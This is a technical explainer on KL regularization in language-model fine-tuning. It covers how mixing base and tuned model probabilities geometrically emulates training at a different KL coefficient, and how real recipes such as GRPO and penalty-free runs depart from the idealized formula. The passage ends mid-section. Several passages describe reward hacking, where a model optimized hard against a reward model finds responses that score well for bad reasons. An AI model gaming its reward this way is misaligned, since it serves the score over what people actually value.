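# Mixing a base and a tuned language model to change the strength of KL regularization

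## Base models, tuned models and the KL penalty

KL regularization is a penalty used in training a language model to keep it close to an earlier version of itself. Developers use it when they train a model to earn a reward, such as a score for how much people would like its answers, because training a model hard to raise the score tends to make it lose abilities it had before. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers choose β before training and usually train another model to try another value. Anyone with both the earlier and later models can approximate a model trained at a different β, with less computation, by combining the two models' probabilities while generating text.

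### Tokens, logits and responses

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits h into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

p(token i) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

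With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves them unchanged. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is always e (about 2.7) times as probable.

The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and computes new logits. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

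π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which gets very small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here −69.3). Small differences per token also compound. If a second model gives each of the same tokens a probability of 0.55, the whole response is almost 14,000 times as probable under that model.

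### The order of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model mostly just continues the text it is given. For example, it might follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer instead. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to make those responses more probable, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Because the examples contain only good responses, they give the model no direct signal about what to avoid.

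Tuning on preferences or rewards follows SFT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to assign any response a score r(x, y). Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, that program can replace the reward model.

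OpenAI's InstructGPT went through this sequence once. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a later, fully open recipe, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For several 2026 models, developers train separate specialist models and merge them into one at the end.

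"The model before tuning" can thus mean any of several checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters). Lambert, like much of the field, uses "base model" only for the pretrained one. A wider sense is more useful for mixing. Here the base model is the checkpoint from before the tuning under discussion, whether pretrained or supervised fine-tuned (SFT), and the tuned model is the result of that tuning, which can be fine-tuning of any kind. In Tülu 3, for example, one could pair the pretrained Llama 3.1 with the final model to capture all of the post-training, or the SFT checkpoint with the preference-tuned one to capture only the preference tuning.

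The reference model is the fixed model from which the KL penalty measures distance. Lambert writes that it is most often the instruction-tuned model. Reward training usually starts from that same checkpoint, in which case the base model and the reference model are the same, but they can differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes a run in which the developers periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured distance from the starting checkpoint, so the run's β does not describe how strongly training kept the final model close to that checkpoint.

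### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all outcomes y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the tuned model from the reference is

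0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

Swapping the two models gives 0.511. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, although practitioners commonly call it one.

The RLHF penalty takes the tuned model as P and the reference as Q, so it weights each response by how often the tuned model produces it. The penalty is large when the tuned model favours a response that is improbable under the reference. If the reference had given A a probability of only 0.01 in the example, the divergence for the same tuned model would be 3.82, about ten times its value in the example. If the reference had given A zero probability, the divergence would be infinite.

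Trainers estimate the KL divergence from samples, because a language model has too many possible responses to sum over. They let the model write many responses, subtract each response's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the model being trained, and average the differences. Each difference is a sum of one term per token, which some training methods use.

### The objective, and what β does

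For each prompt, KL-regularized training looks for the model π that maximizes

(expected reward r(x, y) when y comes from π) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where π_ref is the reference model. β converts divergence into units of reward, so its size means little without the scale of the rewards. If a developer doubles every reward and doubles β as well, the best model stays the same.

The two-response example shows the trade-off. Suppose response A earns a reward of 1 and response B earns 0, and the reference model again gives each a probability of 0.5. The last three columns show the objective's value for four candidate models.

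| Probability of A | KL from reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.11 | −0.37 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | −2.78 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | −5.38 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

At β = 10, the best model stays close to the reference and gives A a probability of about 0.52. At β = 1 that probability is about 0.73, and at β = 0.1 it is well over 0.99. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, in general, as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those to which the reference gives nonzero probability.

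That limit can be harmful because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model optimized hard enough against it finds responses that score well for bad reasons, a problem known as reward hacking. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes both ways of getting β wrong. If β is too large, the tuned model stays close to the SFT model and the tuning achieves little, while if it is too small, the model can overfit the reward and lose coherence or wander off topic. The paper cites a summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in which the quality of summaries, as judged by people, first rose and then fell as models moved further from the SFT model. Lambert shows a similar pattern from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the language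 model against one of the reward models, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains there stopped carrying over to the other.

The best β therefore tends to lie in the middle, but theory does not determine where. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a test of three values in which the middle one, 0.03, gave the best final results on a general-knowledge exam, school mathematics problems and a chat benchmark. Because the experimenters tried only three values and changed a second setting along with β, the result is better evidence that a middle value works best than that 0.03 is the best value. A β that works for one model may also not work for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that KL-constrained training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed stable while the model moved only a small distance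 from the reference, and concludes that the workable amount of divergence varies with model size.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three training methods come up repeatedly in work on mixing.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes responses, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than a second network, the value function, predicted. It also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change the model much on a single batch of responses.

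*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and rates each one against the others, so it doesn't need a value function. GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the loss function rather than to the reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of response pairs, each labeled with the response people preferred, and needs no separate reward model. For each response, DPO computes the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. It trains the tuned model to make this ratio higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. In the loss, β multiplies the logarithms of these ratios.

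PPO's clipping limits how far each update moves the model from its previous version, but many small updates can still take it far from the reference model, which the KL penalty discourages. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports that a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with very tight clipping and no reference model kept drifting further until it over-optimized its reward. Even so, many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models switch the KL penalty off entirely, according to Lambert, and models trained that way have no β to rescale.

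All of these methods only approximate the best model under the objective, and how they approach it can matter as much as the objective itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two training procedures. One kept β constant but replaced the reference with the current model after each round of training. The other kept the original reference and lowered β to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on. If every round reached its optimum, both would produce the same model. In practice, lowering β worked clearly better than keeping it fixed with the original reference, but not as well as changing the reference. The paper's explanation is that the changing reference keeps the model near responses on which the reward model is still accurate. That the two procedures gave different models despite sharing a theoretical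 optimum is a reason to be cautious about any method that uses the optimum to predict what training would have produced.

### The cost of finding β

Liu and colleagues write that the standard way to choose β is to train a model for each value and compare them. Researchers also train several models when they only want to see the trade-off. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots reward against divergence from the SFT model at the end of training, and needed runs with different KL coefficients to spread the points along the curve.

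Repeating training for each value of β is a nuisance with a small model and a serious expense with a large one, especially since other settings need a search too. Lambert quotes the team behind Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on how much computing its training took. To choose a learning rate for SFT alone, the team ran four candidates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and a later continuation of the best one took another 21 days on 224 processors. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily use 10 to 100 times the computing power of the last few training runs. Few developers will repeat a reinforcement learning run of that size for half a dozen values of β, and a user who downloads the finished model usually cannot repeat it at all.

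Such a user can often get a second checkpoint. The Tülu 3 family, for example, includes a 70-billion-parameter model both after SFT and after subsequent preference tuning with DPO. With both checkpoints, one can compute how much more or less probable the preference tuning made any response. Liu and colleagues prove that, for models that reach the exact optimum, these changes in probability and the base model are enough to reconstruct the best model for any other value of β, with no further training.

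## Why changing the KL coefficient gives a geometric mixture

This reconstruction is possible because the best model under the KL-regularized objective has a simple formula, in which β appears only as a divisor of the reward. We can solve the formula for the reward divided by β, rescale the result and put it back into the formula.

Suppose the base model is also the reference model, π_ref, and a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

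### The optimum for one coefficient

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, so both terms fit inside one average, written E:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, without changing which model is best:

−J(π)/β = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

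Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into a single logarithm:

−J(π)/β = E[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not generally sum to 1. In the example they are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to 2.154. Call this sum Z(x). Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

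π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For the three responses, π* is 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. Writing the denominator as Z(x) · π*(y|x) and multiplying back by −β gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π* and lowers the objective otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the proof in this form.

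The example confirms this. The highest attainable value is log 2.154, or 0.768. The base model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its value is 0.268 below the maximum, which is exactly its KL divergence from π*. A model that always answers C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.303, so its value is −0.303, lower than the base model's.

The proof requires β to be positive and Z(x) to be finite, and Z(x) is always finite when rewards are bounded. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) derives the same identity for more general action spaces. The optimization in the proof is over all probability distributions, whereas training searches only those that the network can represent. For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute π* directly, even with the reward model.

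The last equation also implies that a model whose objective is δ below the optimum has a KL divergence of δ/β from π*. A shortfall of 0.1 means a divergence of 0.1 when β is 1, but 2 when β is 0.05. So when β is small, a training run can come close to the best objective and still produce quite a different distribution over responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a related result for training with a fixed limit on divergence. A model that stays within the limit and earns nearly the optimal reward must be close to the optimal model in KL divergence.

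### Substituting another coefficient

Now suppose that a developer has π* for coefficient β and wants the optimum for β/λ, where λ is a positive number. By the same formula, the new optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)/β)

The only unknown is r/β. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y)/β = log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + log Z(x)

Multiplying by λ and exponentiating turns exp(λr/β) into (π*/π_ref)^λ · Z(x)^λ. The factor Z(x)^λ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. The new optimum is therefore

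π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π*(y|x)^λ / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x)^(1−λ) · π*(y′|x)^λ

This is the geometric mixture of the two models with mixing weight λ. Liu and colleagues derive it this way. Computing the numerator requires only the two models' probabilities for the response, not the reward model or the value of β.

For λ = 2, we square each tuned probability and divide by the base probability. This gives 0.129, 0.478 and 1.176, which normalize to 0.072, 0.268 and 0.660. We get the same distribution by solving directly at a KL coefficient of 0.5, which means multiplying the base probabilities by e⁰, e² and e⁴ and normalizing. For λ = 0.5, we take the square root of the product of the two probabilities. The results normalize to 0.439, 0.362 and 0.199, which matches the direct solution at a KL coefficient of 2.

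When λ is between 0 and 1, a response needs a reasonably high probability under both models to stay probable in a geometric mixture. An ordinary average doesn't require this. If one model gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.0001, the average is about 0.25, while the geometric mean is about 0.007 before normalization. When λ is above 1, the exponent on the base probability is negative, so the mixture divides by a power of that probability and favours responses that tuning made more likely.

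The exponents have to sum to 1 for the mixture to change only the KL coefficient. With exponents a on the base model and b on the tuned one, the product is proportional to π_ref^(a+b) · exp(b · r/β). Unless a + b = 1, the mixture also sharpens or flattens the base model, as a change of sampling temperature would. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) studies the larger family without this constraint and shows that changing the temperature of the reference model is equivalent to adding its own log-likelihood to the reward.

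The equality holds for probabilities of whole responses, normalized once over all possible responses. Practical methods normalize at every token instead, which approximates this distribution.

### How reward and divergence change with the mixing weight

The example at five mixing weights looks like this:

| λ | KL coefficient | A | B | C | Expected reward | Variance of reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
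| 0 | infinite | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.59 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 2.02 |

Expected reward and KL divergence both rise as λ increases from zero, and they do so for any reward function. To see why, write s for λ/β and A(s) for the logarithm of the normalizing sum, log Σ π_ref · exp(s · r). The first derivative of A is the expected reward under the mixture, and the second is the variance of the reward. As *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives, the KL divergence from the base model is s times the expected reward, minus A(s). Differentiating with respect to λ gives

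rate of change of expected reward = Var(r) / β

rate of change of KL divergence = λ · Var(r) / β²

A variance is never negative, so neither quantity can fall as λ increases from zero. Both stay constant only if all possible responses have the same reward. In the example, the reward rises fastest near λ = 1, where the probability is spread most evenly, and rises more slowly once C has most of the probability.

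Each mixture also has the highest expected reward of any model at the same KL divergence from the base model. If another model had a higher expected reward at that divergence, it would score higher on the objective at coefficient β/λ, which would contradict the proof that the mixture is optimal there. Varying λ therefore traces the curve of best trade-offs between reward and divergence, which *Temper and Tilt* calls the target of many reinforcement learning methods. The paper also allows a coefficient of zero or below when the reward model may be badly wrong. In a mixture, this corresponds to a negative λ, which moves the model away from the base in the opposite direction and lowers the reward.

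This guarantee covers only the reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the general rule that the average of any other quantity changes with λ at a rate set by its covariance with the reward under the current mixture. Suppose people would value A, B and C at 0, 2 and 1, so the reward model overrates C. The average human value is 0.70 for the base model and 1.10 for the tuned one. This average peaks at about 1.20 near λ = 1.8, then falls to 1.05 at λ = 4, although the reward keeps rising. Increasing λ can therefore cause the same over-optimization as training with too small a β.

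### What two models cannot reveal

Scaling the rewards and β together leaves the optimum unchanged, so the base and tuned models determine the ratio r/β but not r or β separately. Someone who downloads the two models can still compute the mixture at λ = 2 and know that it corresponds to half the original coefficient, without knowing β. To calculate the new coefficient, they need the developer's β, and to compare it with another project's, they also need the scale of the rewards. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fixed the scale by normalizing the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on responses from the base model. Even so, they found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they instead adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence,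 so those runs have no single β.

The second unknown is a constant for each prompt. The implied reward is β times the log ratio of the two models, which equals r(x, y) − β · log Z(x). In the example, the log ratios are −0.768, 0.232 and 1.232. They have the same gaps as the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but each is 0.768 lower. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this shift cannot be recovered from the optimal model, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal model unchanged. Among rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one equals β times the log ratio of a valid model to the reference. Their proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

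The missing constant doesn't affect the mixture, since it cancels in the normalization. But because of it, one can use the implied reward to compare two answers to the same question, but not to tell whether the model answers one question better than another. The average implied reward over the tuned model's own responses to a prompt is β times the KL divergence from the base model. A high average therefore means that tuning changed the responses a lot, whether or not they are good.

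### From robot control to language models

The formula for the optimum is older than its use in language models. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) wanted a learning system to improve on recorded behaviour without losing what the recordings contained, so they maximized expected reward under a hard limit on the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the recorded data. Their solution multiplies the recorded probability of each action by exp(δ/η) and normalizes, where η is determined by the limit rather than chosen by the developer. The term δ is the reward plus the estimated value of the state the action leads to, minus the value of the current state. If a whole response counts as one action and the next prompt does not depend on it, δ differs from the reward only by a constant for each prompt, which cancels, and the formula has the same form as π*. *Universal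 Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) makes the same connection for language models, where the optimum under a binding limit on divergence is again the base model reweighted by an exponential of the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues applied KL-penalized training to OpenAI's GPT-2 and stated the formula without proof. They also used the formula to check how close PPO came to the optimum, with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They sampled many continuations from the base model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the best reward at each level of divergence. After two million training episodes PPO was still well short of the estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger divergences, because the estimate would have needed too many samples. The experiment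 is some evidence that a trained model can approach π*, but it covers only one small model, a simple reward and moderate divergences.

Before reinforcement learning, they divided the initial model's logits by a temperature below 1 and used the sharpened model as the reference. A mixture that used the unsharpened model would not reproduce the optimum at another β, because the formula holds only for the exact reference distribution used in the KL penalty.

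*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) also interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the likelihood, which measures how well each text fits the evidence. Multiplying the two and normalizing gives the posterior, π*. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is the base model's distribution over texts given that the text is inoffensive. In this interpretation, the KL penalty is part of the definition of the target. Without it, the best model would produce only the highest-reward text, which Korbak and colleagues argue would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

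In the Bayesian reading, the mixing weight λ is how strongly the evidence counts, so λ = 0.5 gives it half strength. A mixture at λ = 2 is equivalent to taking the tuned model as the new prior and updating on the same evidence again, which means any mistake in the evidence also counts twice.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also say it does not yet explain why, as Bai and colleagues (2022) found, expected reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The exact optimum does follow this pattern close to the base model. For small λ, the gain in reward is about λ/β times the variance of the reward under the base model, and the KL divergence is about (λ/β)²/2 times that variance, so the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. This approximation does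 not explain why the pattern would persist through a whole training run.

Later work has kept the Bayesian interpretation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for the full sequence of steps that an AI agent takes, and notes that it is the standard argument behind variational inference, a way of approximating posteriors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also adopts the interpretation, but cautions that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. A model whose training was stopped this way may have the same divergence from the base model as an optimum of the KL-regularized objective without being an optimum itself.

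Rafailov and colleagues then solved the formula for the reward and used the result to train models. The log Z(x) term is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared, and the DPO loss needs only probability ratios. Liu and colleagues put the same expression for the reward back into the formula with a different KL coefficient.

### Every tuned model is optimal for some reward

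The mixture identity assumes that the tuned model is the optimum for the reward in question. This is true for any pair of base and tuned models if we define the reward as β times the log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum returns the tuned model exactly, with Z(x) equal to 1.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov et al., 2023) uses this fact to extend the theory to any fine-tuned model. One model it uses is Vicuna, a version of Llama 1 made by supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. That training involved no reward model or KL penalty, but Vicuna is still the optimal policy for the reward defined by its log ratio to Llama 1.

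A mixture at λ = 2 is, by definition, optimal at half the coefficient for the implied reward, so this optimality is not evidence that the mixture will be useful. The developer wants to know what training at half the coefficient would have produced with the actual reward. The mixture shows this only if the differences in implied reward between responses match the differences in actual reward.

Suppose that training on the three responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, stops at a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, instead of the optimal 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. This model still scores better on the objective than the base model does, and its implied reward ranks the responses correctly. But the implied reward puts B only 0.69 above A, and C 2.20 above B, when both gaps should be 1. At λ = 2, the mixture gives C a probability of 0.947, while the optimum at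 half the coefficient gives it 0.660. At λ = 0.5, the mixture gives C 0.293, while the optimum at twice the coefficient gives it 0.199. The mixing weight multiplies every error in the log ratio, so interpolating towards the base model shrinks the errors and extrapolating past the tuned model enlarges them.

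## Choosing the two models by how the tuned one was trained

The size of these errors depends on the training that separates the two models. To change the KL coefficient of one stage of training, we need the checkpoints from just before and just after that stage. The earlier checkpoint should also be the stage's reference model, which in RLHF is usually the SFT checkpoint. Other pairs can still give useful mixtures, but λ then changes something other than a KL coefficient.

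### Reward training with a KL penalty

If training reached its optimum with a fixed reference model and a single β, the log ratio of the tuned model to the reference is r/β plus a constant for each prompt, and the mixture at λ is exactly the optimum at β/λ. Actual training recipes often violate one of these conditions.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, says that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none could work better in some, such as mathematics. A model trained this way has a separate β for each domain. A mixture at λ = 2 halves each β, which keeps their ratios the same, but domains trained without a penalty have no coefficient to halve.

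The original GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, this doubles the reward on a prompt the model gets right half the time and multiplies it by 3.3 on a prompt it gets right a tenth of the time. The effective β therefore differs between prompts and shifts as the model improves. DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the group's average reward without dividing.

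GRPO's penalty term causes a less obvious problem. For each sampled token, GRPO estimates the divergence as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the model in training. The estimate is correct on average, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that its gradient is biased when the estimate goes directly into the loss, as it does in GRPO. If we work out the derivative for samples from the current model, the average turns out to be the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped. For responses of a single token, the optimum under that penalty is

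π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (μ(x) − r(x, y))

where μ(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.272, 0.248 and 0.480, instead of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. The mixture at λ = 2 then gives C 0.875, while retraining with the same loss at half the coefficient would give it 0.715. DeepSeek-V3.2 reweights the estimate to correct the gradient for each token.

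### Stopping early instead of penalizing

Several reports on reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 describe GRPO-style training without a KL penalty. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, explains that the model moved far from the reference even with the penalty, and that keeping a second copy of the model was not worth the compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls dropping the penalty common practice and reports that doing so did not cause over-optimization or instability. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, drops the penalty from the reasoning stage so that the model improves faster. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because the two models together did not fit in the memory of the two available processors.

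These runs have no β, but they still end at a finite distance from the starting checkpoint, because the developers stop them. In an idealized case, the stopping time does exactly what β does. Suppose that each whole response has its own adjustable logit, and that training uses the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that each update then multiplies every probability by an exponential and normalizes. For a single choice of response and a step size of η, the update is

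π_{k+1}(y|x) ∝ π_k(y|x) · exp(η · r(x, y))

The exponents add up over successive updates, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes out for the general case of many actions in a row. After k updates from the starting checkpoint π₀, the model is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(ηk · r(x, y))

This is the formula for π* with ηk in place of 1/β. A hundred updates with a step size of 0.01 give the optimum at β = 1. If we mix that model with the starting checkpoint, λ = 2 gives the model after 200 updates and λ = 0.5 gives the model after 50. So the starting checkpoint is the right base model, and λ multiplies the number of updates.

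When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Suppose training raised a model's accuracy on some prompt from 20% to 60%, which multiplied the odds by 6, from 0.25 to 1.5. The mixture at λ = 2 should have odds of 9, or 90% accuracy, and the mixture at λ = 0.5 should have about 38% accuracy. A developer who saved checkpoints during the run can compare their accuracy with these predictions.

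The same reasoning applies to a penalized run that stopped before reaching its optimum. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) gives the natural-gradient update for training with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty against a uniform reference. If we put the starting checkpoint in place of the uniform distribution and repeat the update k times, with ηβ below 1, the result is the optimum for an effective coefficient of

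β / (1 − (1 − ηβ)^k)

With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the effective coefficient after 100 updates is 1.58. A mixture at λ = 1.58 would lower it to 1, the value a completed run would reach, and a mixture at λ = 2 would lower it to 0.79 rather than 0.5. The coefficient in the developer's settings file is therefore lower than the model's effective coefficient, and the difference shrinks as training continues. As β approaches zero, the effective coefficient approaches 1/(ηk), its value for a run without a penalty.

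Each natural-gradient update is the optimum of a KL-regularized objective in which the current model is the reference and the coefficient is 1/η. Training that periodically replaces its reference is the same process with larger steps. If every round reaches its optimum at coefficient β, then after m rounds the log ratio to the starting checkpoint is m · r/β, so the effective coefficient is β/m. The log ratio to the last reference is only r/β. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes the same accumulation in image-generating models. Using the last reference as the base model therefore rescales only the final round, to a coefficient of β/λ, while using the starting checkpoint rescales all the rounds together.

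The number of rounds is an unreliable measure of m because rounds rarely reach their optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* found that replacing the reference worked better than lowering β on a schedule. In its test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 1,500 total training steps, longer rounds gave a better trade-off between divergence and reward. Some recipes replace the reference continually, such as the baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which penalizes distance from whichever version of the model produced the latest responses. This penalty slows each step but does not limit the total distance from the start, so for mixing, the run is closer to one without a penalty.

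### Where real reward training departs from the formula

Developers train language models with ordinary gradients, which weight each response by how often the model produces it. If each response has its own logit, an ordinary gradient step changes that logit in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − average reward). In the three-response example, the average reward is 0.5, so the first step changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to −0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. The logits of B and C rise equally, although C has twice the reward, because the model produces C a third as often. After a short run, the log ratio would then be the same for B and C, and no mixing weight could recover the difference in their rewards.

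In practice, a response has to appear at least once during training before its reward can directly affect the model, so extrapolation has nothing to amplify if training never found the rewarded response. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quote and rewarded only the full quote. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with a rate of about 0.5% never learned it, although the idealized update would have raised a probability of 0.5% from the first step. The two models also differ in other ways, but changing the rate by fine-tuning had the same effect. Models first trained on the quote learned quickly, and those first trained to avoid it failed.

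The count k is also hard to interpret for a real run. Each specialist model in *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) went through 300 GRPO steps without a KL penalty, training on each prompt about three times. The rest of the change in its answers to a prompt came from training on other prompts.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyses how updates spread in this way. A model computes its logits from an internal feature vector, and in the two models Tomihari measured, the vectors for different inputs pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. When features are this similar, part of each update also raises the probability of the rewarded tokens in other contexts. Because the model sampled those tokens itself, the update tends to increase its confidence in tokens that were already likely. The log ratio includes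 this extra confidence along with the reward, and a mixture with λ above 1 amplifies both.

Training with random rewards separates the two effects. If every response has the same expected reward, the optimum is the starting checkpoint at any β, so the log ratio should be zero. Yet Clay and colleagues report that training with random rewards on a broad set of prompts made a model's outputs more random and reduced its abilities. On a narrow set, random rewards could improve performance if the model already gave the right answers a high probability.

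Dropping the penalty can also damage the model in other ways, and the log ratio includes that damage. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty on models that process images and text. The model trained without it did better on the reasoning test but consistently worse on general benchmarks. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that, in models trained from scratch on controlled tasks, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its error rose during training. The Olmo 3 team saw no such instability, so this does not happen with every training recipe, but a model that has degraded this way is a poor choice for extrapolation.

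Finally, the network may be unable to represent the optimum, π*. Any shortfall in the objective is proportional to the KL divergence from π*, so a limited network ends at the closest model it can represent. For example, if the network can only change B and C by the same factor, training has the same effect as if both had a reward of 1.25, their average reward weighted by base probability. A, B and C then have probabilities of 0.301, 0.525 and 0.175. The mixture still matches what this network would learn at another β, because the average stays at 1.25. In a real network, however, the averages depend on which responses the model produces during training, and these change with β.

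### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimizes the average of −log π(y|x) over the demonstrations. If the network could represent any distribution, the minimum would be the distribution that the demonstrations came from, p_demo. The log ratio to the starting model π₀ would then be
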